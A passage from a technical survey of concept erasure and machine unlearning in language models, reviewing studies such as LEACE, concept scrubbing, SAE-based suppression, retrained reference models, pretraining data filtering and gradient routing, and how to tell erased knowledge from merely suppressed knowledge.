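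Several groups have built nonlinear erasers, but none yet certifies that the concept is gone. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, remove a concept in small steps and periodically train a new nonlinear probe from scratch, because a new probe can find traces that the old one no longer detects. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that earlier nonlinear methods may only make a concept harder to recover, not remove it. They prove that their own method removes it under ideal conditions, but add that training on finite data isn't guaranteed to reach those conditions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear method from recovering the concept without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could encode the concept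 like an encrypted message.

Even for linear probes, the guarantee is exact only on the vectors used to compute the edit. A fully fitted linear probe must have an AUROC of 0.5 on those vectors, so that result confirms only that the edit was computed correctly and provides no evidence about new text. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and also shows that a concept can remain linearly readable within subgroups of the data.

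Suppose, for example, that 90% of texts that mention a certain poison are about chemistry, compared with 10% of other texts, and that some linear score is one point higher on chemistry texts. If nothing else affects the score, it averages 0.9 on texts that mention the poison and 0.1 on the rest. LEACE has to make these averages equal. If the score still separates chemistry from other subjects by one point, then within each subject the texts that mention the poison must now score 0.8 points lower than the others. Someone who looks only at chemistry texts can therefore still detect the poison, now from lower scores rather than higher ones. He and his colleagues prove that this is unavoidable whenever the two labels are associated and a linear signal for the subject remains. They also observed it in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where most patients with a chest tube had a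 collapsed lung. After LEACE erased the chest tube from the image vectors, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Cutting at every layer

A concept erased at one layer can reappear at the next. A later layer can turn a nonlinear trace of it into a linear one, and attention can bring in information from neighbouring words. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the second, and repeat this through the last layer. Fitting all the edits at once on the original model could fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

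Researchers used scrubbing to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the error at 0.69, so the number of dimensions deleted doesn't explain the increase. An older method called SAL also removes all the linear information about parts of speech, but it changes the representations more. It raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 achieved by guessing words from their frequency alone. The difference between the two methods must come from damage to other information. Someone who had used only SAL would have attributed all of the loss to the missing concept.

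Some evidence suggests that linear erasure can remove most of the information a model uses about a concept. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that scrubbing removed most of the syntactic information that small models relied on for translation and semantic parsing, while word-for-word translation became only slightly worse. The paper checked the removal with a linear probe, so the drop in task performance is better evidence.

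Scrubbing doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the editing step restores the original model. Belrose and colleagues also leave open whether a model trained with such edits in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly and so bypass them.

LEACE also poses a difficulty for tests of absence detection because it needs a label for every vector. Vectors can be labeled by whether the text is about the poison, but not by whether the model knows how to make it. Erasing the topic may prevent the model from using what it knows, but the knowledge could still be in the weights. Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on concepts much narrower than parts of speech, and knowledge of a single subject would be one.

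### Two features on one axis

A small network makes it possible to check whether a feature that has disappeared from the output is still inside. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained an autoencoder that compresses 16 input features into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs them:

h = Ex,  x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

The encoder E turns the input x into the hidden state h. The decoder U and the biases b turn h into the output x̂, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature is present in about 10% of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. With 16 features in four dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. In the main experiment, the researchers gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions, so together they contribute e_B·(x_B − x_A) to the hidden state, where e_B is B's direction. Any linear edit that deletes this axis deletes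 both A and B.

When the two directions are close but not on the same axis, a linear edit can remove one and keep the other, at a cost. Let u and v be the directions of A and B, each of length 1, and let ρ be their cosine similarity. If an edit P keeps u unchanged and sends v to zero, then the largest factor by which it stretches any vector is at least

1/√(1 − ρ²)

To see why, split u into a part ρv along v and a part √(1 − ρ²)·s perpendicular to it. The edit deletes the first part and has to rebuild all of u from the second, which is shorter than u, so it stretches s by the factor above. This factor is 1.15 at ρ = 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99, and the edit also amplifies anything else that lies along s. No such edit exists at ρ = 1 or −1. A researcher who wants to remove one concept from a group of closely related ones may have to choose between damaging the others and amplifying noise.

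Samanta and colleagues compared two ways of removing B from the same 30 networks. LEACE lowered the AUROC for detecting B in the output from 0.853 to 0.502, but more than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440. Continuing training with a penalty on B's output while keeping the encoder frozen lowered the AUROC to 0.504 and didn't affect A. The two results look the same in B's output, but the second method leaves the hidden state unchanged.

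### Restoring one number

In a larger set of 100 networks with opposite features, Samanta and colleagues suppressed B in the same way and then restored only the bias of B's output to its value before the suppression. This raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. This partial recovery shows that the training had mostly hidden B's signal by pushing it below zero, where ReLU outputs only zero.

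Suppose, for example, that B with strength m adds m to the score that enters ReLU, A with strength m subtracts m, and suppression has lowered the bias to −0.8. An input with only B at strength 0.5 then scores −0.3, and one with only A at strength 0.5 scores −1.3, so ReLU outputs 0 for both. Raising the bias to −0.1 changes the scores to 0.4 and −0.6, so the output is now positive only for B.

The researchers also tried a patch that doesn't work, which replaces ReLU with the absolute value. In the example above, the output would rise to 0.3 for the input with B and to 1.3 for the input with A, the wrong feature. In the real networks, this patch reduced the error on inputs containing B from 0.397 to 0.229, close to the 0.223 achieved by restoring the bias. On those inputs alone, the patch would have looked like a recovery. But the AUROC was 0.159, much worse than guessing, because the output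 was generally higher on inputs without B. Researchers who claim to have recovered suppressed knowledge should therefore show that the model distinguishes right cases from wrong ones, not merely that it has started to produce the missing output.

### When the encoder can change

B's survival was unsurprising because the encoder was frozen, so training could not alter the hidden state. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train at the same rate as the decoder, the length of B's vector in the hidden state fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias now gave an AUROC of only 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511, so B was gone by the usual checks.

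A more flexible probe built from decision trees still detected B, with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. B is independent of the other features in this experiment, so every probe would score about 0.5 if the hidden state contained no information about B. By the definition used here, B was therefore suppressed rather than erased. But the remaining trace was fragile. When the researchers added noise equal to 10% of the hidden state's original size, the tree probe's AUROC fell to 0.502, compared with 0.915 under the same noise before suppression.

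Most of the weakening came from training on the other features, not from the penalty on B. Starting from networks with B already suppressed, the researchers unfroze the encoder and trained only the 15 other outputs, and B's vector shrank to 0.0025. When they did the same with B absent from the inputs, it stayed at 0.2. Training only B's own output reduced it to 0.176. Their explanation is that B interferes with the reconstruction of the other features without helping to predict them, so training on those features shrinks B's vector. This suggests that training on the retain set in an unlearning method might contribute to the erasure. Real concepts are rarely independent of everything else, though, and training on retained text would tend to preserve a concept that helps to predict it.

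These results come from a tiny network with known input features, and Samanta and colleagues do not claim that unlearning in language models works the same way. Restoring the bias also requires a saved copy of it, and the result depends on the architecture. With an additional trainable layer, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.538. In a network that used GELU, a smoother function, instead of ReLU, suppression made B's output about twenty times smaller, but the AUROC stayed at 0.851. The experiments are best read as counterexamples showing that neither a silent output nor a failed linear probe is enough to label a feature as erased.

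### When a score falls because the model is damaged

In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) tried to remove knowledge about cyberattacks from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a full-sized diffusion language model. This kind of model starts with a masked answer and fills in the blanks over several passes. Seo and Kim tested the result with WMDP-Cyber, a set of 1,987 four-option multiple-choice questions.

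At three layers, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the 64 features that were most active on cyber texts relative to general texts. They then fine-tuned the model to reduce its activations along those features' decoder directions, with additional training to preserve its general abilities. For comparison, they did the same with 64 randomly chosen SAE features and with 64 random directions unrelated to the SAE. The results below use a fairly strong suppression setting, and the general questions come from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

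| Directions suppressed | Cyber questions correct | General questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.03% | 64.61% |
| Random directions | 32.36% | 62.19% |
| Random SAE features | 30.23% | 61.69% |
| Selected SAE features | 26.82% | 60.34% |

Ablating the selected features lowered the cyber score by 16.2 points, almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Ablating random SAE features lowered it by 12.8 points, about four fifths as much, and ablating random directions lowered it by about two thirds as much. Only the 3.4 points beyond the drop from random features can be credited to choosing the right features.

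Seo and Kim then had the models write their answers to 100 of the cyber questions. The original model never left an answer empty. After suppression of the selected features, 91% of answers were empty, compared with 90% after suppression of random directions. This didn't show in the multiple-choice score because the score counts whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's choice, however low that probability is. Before suppression, the four letters together typically had a probability of about 98%. With the selected features suppressed, they had about 0.2%, so the model would almost never give any of them as its answer. For 24 of the 100 questions, the suppressed model was scored as choosing the right letter but wrote nothing when asked to answer.

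The small drop on the general questions doesn't rule out damage either. Part of the fine-tuning specifically preserved the model's relative preferences among the four letters on similar questions, but not the total probability of those letters. A model could therefore keep a good MMLU score while losing the ability to answer.

At weaker settings, the advantage of the selected features was less consistent. In a separate comparison with three training runs per condition, the average cyber score fell from 43.02% to 41.17% with selected features, 41.10% with random directions, and 42.52% with random SAE features. The selection therefore appeared to help when compared with random SAE features, but not when compared with random directions.

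Part of the problem may be that suppressing a feature's direction can remove more than the feature. An SAE feature is active only when the activations point along its direction in the positive sense. If general texts have large activations in the opposite sense, the feature is inactive on them, but they depend on the direction even more than the cyber texts do. Seo and Kim found this pattern in LLaDA at the early and middle stages of generation. The selected features were more active on cyber texts, but general texts had larger activations along the corresponding directions. A researcher who deletes such a direction and labels the feature's concept as missing has therefore also removed something else, possibly more important to the model.

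### What a cut certifies

A LEACE edit guarantees that a concept has no linear trace at the edited layer, but only on the data used to fit the edit and for classifiers given all the texts together. Scrubbing extends this guarantee to every edited layer. Silencing an output guarantees only that the feature can't be detected from that output. Suppressing SAE directions through fine-tuning only shrinks the activations along those directions, so a detector of any kind might still find the concept. None of these procedures shows that the knowledge has been removed from the weights.

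A LEACE edit can still be a useful test of a crosscoder, because the gap it creates should be easy to detect. Suppose the crosscoder is trained on a model and its edited copy, at the layer of the edit. Suppose also that one feature is active at constant strength exactly when the concept is present, and that no other feature correlates with it. The feature's best decoder vector for the edited copy is then the covariance of that copy's activations with the feature, divided by the feature's variance. LEACE has set this covariance to zero, so the decoder vector should shrink to zero and the relative norm R should reach 1.

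A successful result is harder to interpret because the label and the crosscoder's decoder both depend on linear traces. If the concept survives in a nonlinear form, both will class it as absent, and the tool will be scored as correct when it is wrong. Researchers can reduce this risk by running nonlinear probes on the edited activations and relabelling the concept as suppressed if the probes recover more of it than they would from a model that was never taught it. They can also make a second copy with a random ablation of the same size. If the tool reports the concept missing from that copy too, it is probably detecting general damage from the ablation rather than the loss of the concept.

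## Models retrained without the knowledge

A model retrained without the forget set cannot be suppressing knowledge specific to that set, because it never learned any. This makes it the most reliable example of missing knowledge and the baseline for probes and relearning tests.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the word "unlearning" only for attempts to match this reference. Their definition refines the earlier formula by comparing distributions, because training involves chance and repeating it on the same data gives a slightly different model each time. If Θ′ is the unlearned model and Θ_R the reference, unlearning succeeds approximately when

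Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

where L(·) is the distribution of models that a procedure can produce, Dist is a chosen measure of distance and τ is a tolerance. A single retrained model is only one draw from the second distribution. A gap between it and an unlearned model is informative only if it is larger than the usual gap between two retrained models.

When retraining takes too much compute, or the original data and code are unavailable, Yoon and colleagues suggest using the best available substitute and stating what it approximates. The substitute could be a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint saved before the model saw the forget set. If the model learned the forget set during fine-tuning, researchers can also repeat just the fine-tuning without it. Small models need little enough compute to do this dozens of times, provided the researchers teach the facts themselves.

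### Invented facts in nine small models

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, retrained nine open models from five families (Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo-2) without selected facts. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters. They made up facts about nonsense names, so that no model could have seen them before. To make a "knowing" model, they trained each original model on four facts to be forgotten later and four to be kept, using three phrasings per fact and mixing in ordinary Wikipedia text. To make the reference, they repeated this training from the original model without the four facts to be forgotten. They ran both versions of the training with five random seeds per model, which gave 45 cells, each containing an original model, a "knowing" model and a reference.

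The facts to be kept prevent a trivial solution. Without them, someone could unlearn perfectly by restoring the original model.

Yang and Yeung then applied up to five unlearning methods to each knowing model, with four settings per method, and obtained 820 candidates. Gradient ascent and NPO both included extra training on the facts to be kept. KL reversion trains the model to predict like the original on the forgotten facts and like the knowing model on the others. Task-vector negation subtracts from the weights a multiple of the change that comes from learning only the forgotten facts, and masking switches off selected weights.

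### Why a loss below the reference level is a bad sign

The experiment measures a model's knowledge by its loss in nats, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A lower loss indicates more knowledge. The loss is 0.69 nats when p is one half and 6.9 nats when p is one in a thousand.

A common way to judge an unlearned model is to compare its predictions with the reference model's on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung also measured the loss on paraphrases kept out of both training and unlearning. Unlearned models that matched the reference well on the trained phrasings still knew the facts, because their loss on the paraphrases was on average 2.82 nats below the level for facts a model has never learned (95% confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16). This gap corresponds to a probability of the correct answer about 17 times as high. If unlearning had gone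 too far and made the answers less likely than in a never-taught model, the loss would have been above that level.

A researcher can have the right reference model and still mislabel the facts by asking both models the wrong questions. The problem was worst for the methods that train on a loss (KL reversion, gradient ascent and NPO). For 77–87% of their candidates, a statistical test described below detected leftover knowledge in the paraphrases. Task-vector negation and masking made the models forget across phrasings, but also damaged their knowledge of the facts they were meant to keep.

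### How much two retrained models differ

Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference three times in one cell per family and compared the rebuilds' losses on held-out phrasings of each fact. In the median family, the 90th percentile of the differences was 0.93 nats, so two models that both lacked the knowledge differed by more than that on one fact in ten. Across families, this percentile ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats, with Qwen the highest. These estimates are rough because they rest on only three rebuilds per family.

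Noise of this kind should raise the loss about as often as it lowers it, so it can't explain the average of −2.82 nats. But for a single fact in a Qwen model, a gap of that size could be due to chance. Tests of absence detection need a label for each fact, so they require several references, or at least an estimate of how much the references vary.

*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning results can depend heavily on which trained model the researchers start from, while the retrained baseline typically varies less. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that small initial differences grew during unlearning in experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B over four seeds. A detector's score on one unlearned model may therefore depend partly on that model's seed.

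Because retraining is noisy, a researcher could also run a diffing tool on two reference models that both lack the forgotten facts, as a control. Any knowledge the tool reports as missing from one of them is due to chance in training. The number of such reports gives a baseline for judging the tool's results when it compares a reference model with the model that has the facts.

### A certificate that the reference failed

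Yang and Yeung wanted a test that could certify good unlearning when no reference is available. Their first version had three conditions. A statistical screen must find no leftover knowledge of the forgotten facts, and the loss on the facts to be kept must be at most 0.5 nats. The candidate must also pass a "round trip": after it is taught the forgotten facts again, its predictions on other material must return to within 0.5 nats of those of the model before unlearning. They reasoned that reteaching should restore a cleanly unlearned model but not a damaged one.

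Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all three conditions, but this is weak evidence against unlearning because the reference models failed the same test in 44 of the 45 cells. The references met the condition on kept facts in 11 cells and the round-trip condition in 7. Even the knowing models, which had been trained on the kept facts and never unlearned anything, met the condition on those facts in only 4 cells. Their median loss was 1.20 nats, so meeting the threshold required better recall than the training had produced. Teaching the forgotten facts again to a knowing model moved its other predictions by more than 0.5 nats in 31 cells, mostly because the extra training made it drift.

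The researchers then set new thresholds based on the references' results and the retraining noise in each family. This time, 38 candidates in 15 cells passed. Of these, 29 were Qwen models, whose large retraining noise allowed the widest tolerance. When the researchers applied the smallest of these tolerances to every family, only 4 candidates passed. A noisy reference therefore makes it easier for an unlearned model to count as equivalent to a never-taught one.

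### A screen for leftover knowledge

The screen held up better. For each forgotten fact i, it takes the candidate's loss on held-out phrasings and subtracts the original model's loss:

Δᵢ = loss_candidate(i) − loss_original(i)

It does the same for control facts of the same kind that none of the models ever saw. Subtracting the original's loss corrects for some facts being easier to guess than others. The control facts correct for general damage, which tends to raise the loss on both groups. If the original has a loss of 8 on a forgotten fact and the candidate has 5, then Δ = −3. If the loss on a control fact falls only from 7.5 to 7.3, its Δ is −0.2, and the gap between the two Δ values suggests leftover knowledge. The screen rejects a candidate if the Δ values for its forgotten facts rank significantly below those for its control facts.

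For the final check, Yang and Yeung used phrasings they had kept sealed until then. The screen separated the two clear cases almost perfectly, rejecting the knowing model in all 45 cells and accepting the reference in 44. In an earlier check with other phrasings, it accepted the reference in 43.

Suppressed knowledge was much harder to detect. The researchers took the knowing model and subtracted 10 from the scores it gives to the forgotten answers just before they become probabilities, so the resulting model certainly still had the facts. The screen accepted this model in 28 of 45 cells, because it checks only for losses that are too low. Adding the other tests that run the model without training it reduced this to 12 cells. The researchers also built a router that sends any question naming a forgotten subject to the original model and all other questions to the knowing model. The screen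 rejected the router in 35 of the 45 cells, because answers from the original model have a Δ of exactly 0 while the knowing model has drifted on the control facts.

An acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer knows a fact. Of the 322 candidates that survived the screen, the researchers could show for only 28% that the typical gap between forgotten and control facts was within 0.93 nats.

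### Why four control facts are too few

Yang and Yeung also derived a limit on how few facts such a test can use. Take four forgotten facts and four control facts and rank all eight by Δ. If the candidate treats both kinds alike, the forgotten facts are equally likely to occupy any four of the eight ranks, and there are

C(8, 4) = 70

ways to choose four ranks. The strongest possible evidence of leftover knowledge is that the forgotten facts take the four lowest ranks. This happens by chance with probability 1/70, or about 0.014.

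The smallest p-value the test can produce is 0.014, which would be below the usual significance level of 0.05 for a single candidate. But the researchers tested 16 or 20 candidates per cell, and with more tests, one is more likely to look significant by chance. They therefore used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value among K candidates to be at most 0.05/K. This threshold is about 0.0031 for 16 candidates and 0.0025 for 20, so the test can't exclude any candidate, however much of the knowledge that candidate retains.

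With 16 control facts there are C(20, 4) = 4,845 possible sets of ranks, so the smallest p-value is about 0.0002, well below both limits. In general, m forgotten facts and n control facts are enough to exclude a candidate only if

C(m + n, m) ≥ K/α

where α is the significance level. On the same 820 candidates, the exact test excluded none with 4 control facts and 498 with 16. Eight would have been just enough to make exclusion possible, as C(12, 4) = 495 exceeds the 400 required for 20 candidates.

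Adding control facts takes little work because the researchers only have to run the models on more text, whereas adding forgotten facts means changing the training. Meeting the bound doesn't guarantee that the test will detect small traces of knowledge, and four forgotten facts are still a small sample. But the bound applies to anyone who uses this kind of rank test to show that a detector scores missing facts differently from controls, so when such a test finds "no significant difference", that may have been the only possible result.

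### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

Four invented facts are a very small gap. Researchers can create a larger one, such as ignorance of a whole subject, by filtering the data before pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments), one on the full data and others on data without texts related to biological threats.

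The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two keywords from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. This excluded over 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the keywords would have excluded. The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that scores each possible answer separately. They stayed above chance on multiple-choice questions, which may reflect leftover knowledge or skill at guessing. In the original question set, always choosing the longest answer is correct 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

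O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the knowledge, and held up for over ten times as much training as earlier safeguards applied to finished models. This makes them much better examples of missing knowledge than most unlearned models. The team released the filtered and unfiltered models, so others can test absence detectors on them without paying for the training.

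### When suppression slows learning more than ignorance does

Relearning tests treat fast learning as a sign of hidden knowledge, but slow learning is not a reliable measure of absence, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show in *DETER*. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. For the DETER models, they also interrupted pretraining every 50 steps for one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents. These models processed medical text during pretraining, but only in steps that made them worse at predicting it.

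Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical articles from the PubMed database. They counted how many fine-tuning tokens each model needed before it predicted unseen PubMed text as accurately as a model pretrained on the unfiltered data. For comparison, they applied RMU to the finished filtered models.

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression (DETER) |
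|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, the suppressed model needed about twenty times as much medical text as the filtered one, even though the filtered model is the closest this experiment has to a model never taught medicine. If slow learning measured missing knowledge, the suppressed model would have to know far less medicine than a model trained with nearly all medical documents removed. Some of that difference could be real, because the filtered model may have picked up medical knowledge from documents the filter missed or from related subjects, and suppression may have removed such knowledge. But the suppressed model may also know as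 much as the filtered one and be harder to train on medical text. Glarou and Jaggi do not settle the cause and suggest examining the models' internal representations.

A high initial loss doesn't explain why the models are slow to catch up. In another experiment with 113-million-parameter models, the researchers let pretraining and suppression share the optimizer's running record of past updates. This raised the initial PubMed loss to 10.99 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 when the records were separate. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps, and the two models needed almost the same amount of text to catch up (1.62 and 1.66 times as much as with filtering alone).

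The largest filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, which is only two or three training steps. Someone with no filtered model for comparison could easily have concluded from such fast relearning that the medical knowledge had been there all along. It seems more likely that the model was getting used to the style of PubMed articles. When the 521-million-parameter filtered model reached the target on PubMed text, its loss on the answers to medical exam and reference questions was still 1.54 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with a gap of 1.37 nats before fine-tuning. It had caught up on the text without getting better at the questions, which may be why O'Brien and colleagues, who measured recovery by questions, found filtered models so much more resistant to relearning.

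A relearning test must therefore use the same data and the same measure of success for the unlearned model and the reference. Even then, an unlearned model that learns as slowly as the reference may lack the knowledge, or unlearning may have made it resistant to training on the subject. The DETER results come from a single pretraining run per model, and all the models eventually caught up. The largest suppressed model did so after training on an amount of text equal to 0.01% of its pretraining data.

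### What gets past a filter

Filtering by subject is never exact. Glarou and Jaggi's classifier removed 99% of medical documents, but if a corpus contains a million of them, 10,000 remain. Reaching 99% also meant removing many other documents, and only 45% of those removed were medical. The threshold that best balanced missed medical documents against wrongly removed ones would have left 15% of medical documents in the data. These percentages depend on labels from a language model, which agreed well but not perfectly with the researchers' own labels on 300 documents.

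Both kinds of error affect tests of absence detection. Missed documents can teach the model facts that the researcher has labelled as missing. Documents removed by mistake can leave gaps in neighbouring subjects that the researcher has labelled as present, so a correct report of such a gap is counted as a false positive. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so their models probably lack some harmless biology as well.

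Even a perfect filter would leave facts that a model can infer from other text. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may answer a question about the removed data correctly because the same information appears elsewhere. This happens even with invented facts. TOFU, a common unlearning test, consists of questions about fictitious authors. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and found that its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly. The model had never seen those other authors, so it must have learned patterns that the whole set shares.

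Yang and Yeung found the same problem in the losses. A version of Phi-1.5 retrained without a tenth of the TOFU authors had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the questions it had never seen, compared with about 8 on new control questions. Their screen rejected every unlearned candidate because none could reach the control level, but the retrained model couldn't reach it either. For facts like these, the retrained model is a valid standard for unlearning but a poor example of missing knowledge, and a detector that finds nothing missing from it may well be right.

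Researchers can check whether the retained text gives a fact away before they label that fact. Yang and Yeung give the original model the supporting text along with the question, measure its loss on the answer, and subtract the knowing model's loss without that text. If the difference is close to zero, the retained text probably gives the fact away. When they controlled how much of each fact the retained text implied, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference between the reference and the knowing model.

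The text used to run a detector can supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage that contained the answer. If the texts given to a crosscoder state the missing facts, both of the models it compares may therefore represent them. To find out which facts a model lacks, researchers also need texts that require a fact without stating it.

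## Knowledge confined to known weights and then removed

Retraining a model without a subject takes a full training run for each subject removed, and the new model differs by chance from the original in many other ways. Researchers can avoid both problems by training one model to store a subject in designated weights and then switching those weights off. The two versions are otherwise identical, so they make a good test for detectors of missing knowledge if the knowledge is stored only in the designated weights.

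### Why researchers have to choose the place first

Nobody has an independent record of where an ordinary model stores a fact. Attribution methods try to locate it by ranking weights or neurons by how much each contributes to a given answer. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that using one attribution method as the answer key for another is circular. Two methods could choose 90% of the same neurons and both be wrong. The paper also cites experiments by Chang and colleagues in which attribution picked largely the same neurons for different memorized texts. Even if correct, such results would be too coarse to show where one text is stored.

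The way out is to decide where a fact will go before the model sees it. At each training step, the computer calculates a gradient gᵢ for every weight θᵢ, which shows how a small change in that weight would change the loss. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Multiplying the gradient by a mask mᵢ, which is 1 for designated weights and 0 for all others, confines the learning to the designated weights (in its simplest form, with step size η):

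θᵢ ← θᵢ − η·mᵢ·gᵢ

All the weights still take part in the model's predictions, but a text about the chosen subject can change only some of them.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this technique, in which researchers add extra neurons to a model, direct the learning from chosen texts into them, and delete them after training. The paper found that related knowledge also ends up in the designated part of the model, an effect it calls absorption. In one model, the researchers let the word "California" train only one internal dimension in most of the layers. The words most closely aligned with that dimension afterwards included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had never routed there. Absorption helps when the labels are incomplete, but it also means that deleting the designated part can remove more than the researcher labelled.

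Deleting the weights that hold the knowledge can also do general damage. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts relevant to biological weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web pages and tried to restore the lost knowledge with 20 steps on two of the weapons-related texts. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the weapons-related texts, compared with 0.03 on web pages. The removal was therefore targeted to some degree, but a diffing tool applied right after the deletion would have found mostly general damage.

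### LACUNA: personal data in chosen weights

Boglioni and colleagues used masks to build a test for unlearning methods. They continued training two open models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, on ordinary text mixed with material about 1,200 synthetic people. The material included articles, forum posts and question-and-answer pairs with email addresses, phone numbers and other details. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the maskable weights. The maskable weights are all the weights except those in the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks of the network. A text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change every weight.

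The researchers chose the weights individually and at random. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorized the data well enough to be useful. Even with 5%, the models memorized less than without masks. The researchers therefore kept only people whose details they could extract by asking. They assigned three groups to the forget set and three to the retain set, so the facts to forget and the facts to keep were in different weights.

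They then measured each unlearning method's localization precision, meaning how well its changes pick out the weights that received the forgotten facts. Every weight gets a label, 1 if it belongs to the forget groups and 0 otherwise, and a score sᵢ. The simplest score is the size of the change that unlearning made:

sᵢ = |θᵢ(after unlearning) − θᵢ(before unlearning)|

Localization precision is the AUROC of this score, which is the probability that a random weight inside the forget mask has a higher score than a random weight outside it. Suppose two weights inside the mask changed by 0.5 and 0.1, and two outside changed by 0.3 and 0. The inside weight changed more in three of the four inside-outside pairs, so the precision is 0.75. Boglioni and colleagues also tried other scores, such as how far unlearning reversed the change made when the model learned the facts, and reported whichever gave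 the highest AUROC.

They tested three existing methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't need a copy of the original model. AlphaEdit rewrites matrices in layers where earlier research had located facts, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change. For comparison, the researchers gave a fourth method, OracleGrad, the true forget mask. It applies gradient difference, one of the simplest unlearning methods, but only to the weights inside the mask. These are the results for email addresses in the 1B model:

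| Method | Forgotten answers still correct | Retained answers correct | Localization precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

The two middle columns show how many tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true beginning of each answer. SimNPO is the best of the three standard methods, but its changes hardly distinguish weights that received the forgotten facts from any others. MemFlex left fewer forgotten tokens correct than SimNPO in six of the eight combinations of model and data type, but it also cut the probability of the retained answers to about a third or less. SimNPO had a different drawback, lowering the 7B model's scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points.

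OracleGrad's high precision follows almost automatically from its access to the mask. It can't change weights outside the mask, so its score probably falls short of 1 because some weights inside didn't change either. A pair in which neither weight changes counts as half. If a share q of the inside weights stayed the same, the precision would be 1 − q/2, so a score of 0.915 would mean q is about 17%.

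The other methods score low partly because of how the test is designed. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole components of a network, but LACUNA scatters each group's weights evenly over all components. A method that changed every weight in the right layers and none elsewhere would still score 0.5, because the forget mask covers the same share of every layer. If ordinary models store facts in particular components, choosing components could work better on those models than it does here.

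### Does precision go with erasure?

To see whether the facts were still recoverable, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on questions about other people the models had memorized. They then prompted each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had details leaked at least once. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the forgotten details, so correct answers had to come from the model's memory or from guessing. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many email addresses, those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. Some of these addresses may have been guessed, since the researchers count email addresses among the more predictable details.

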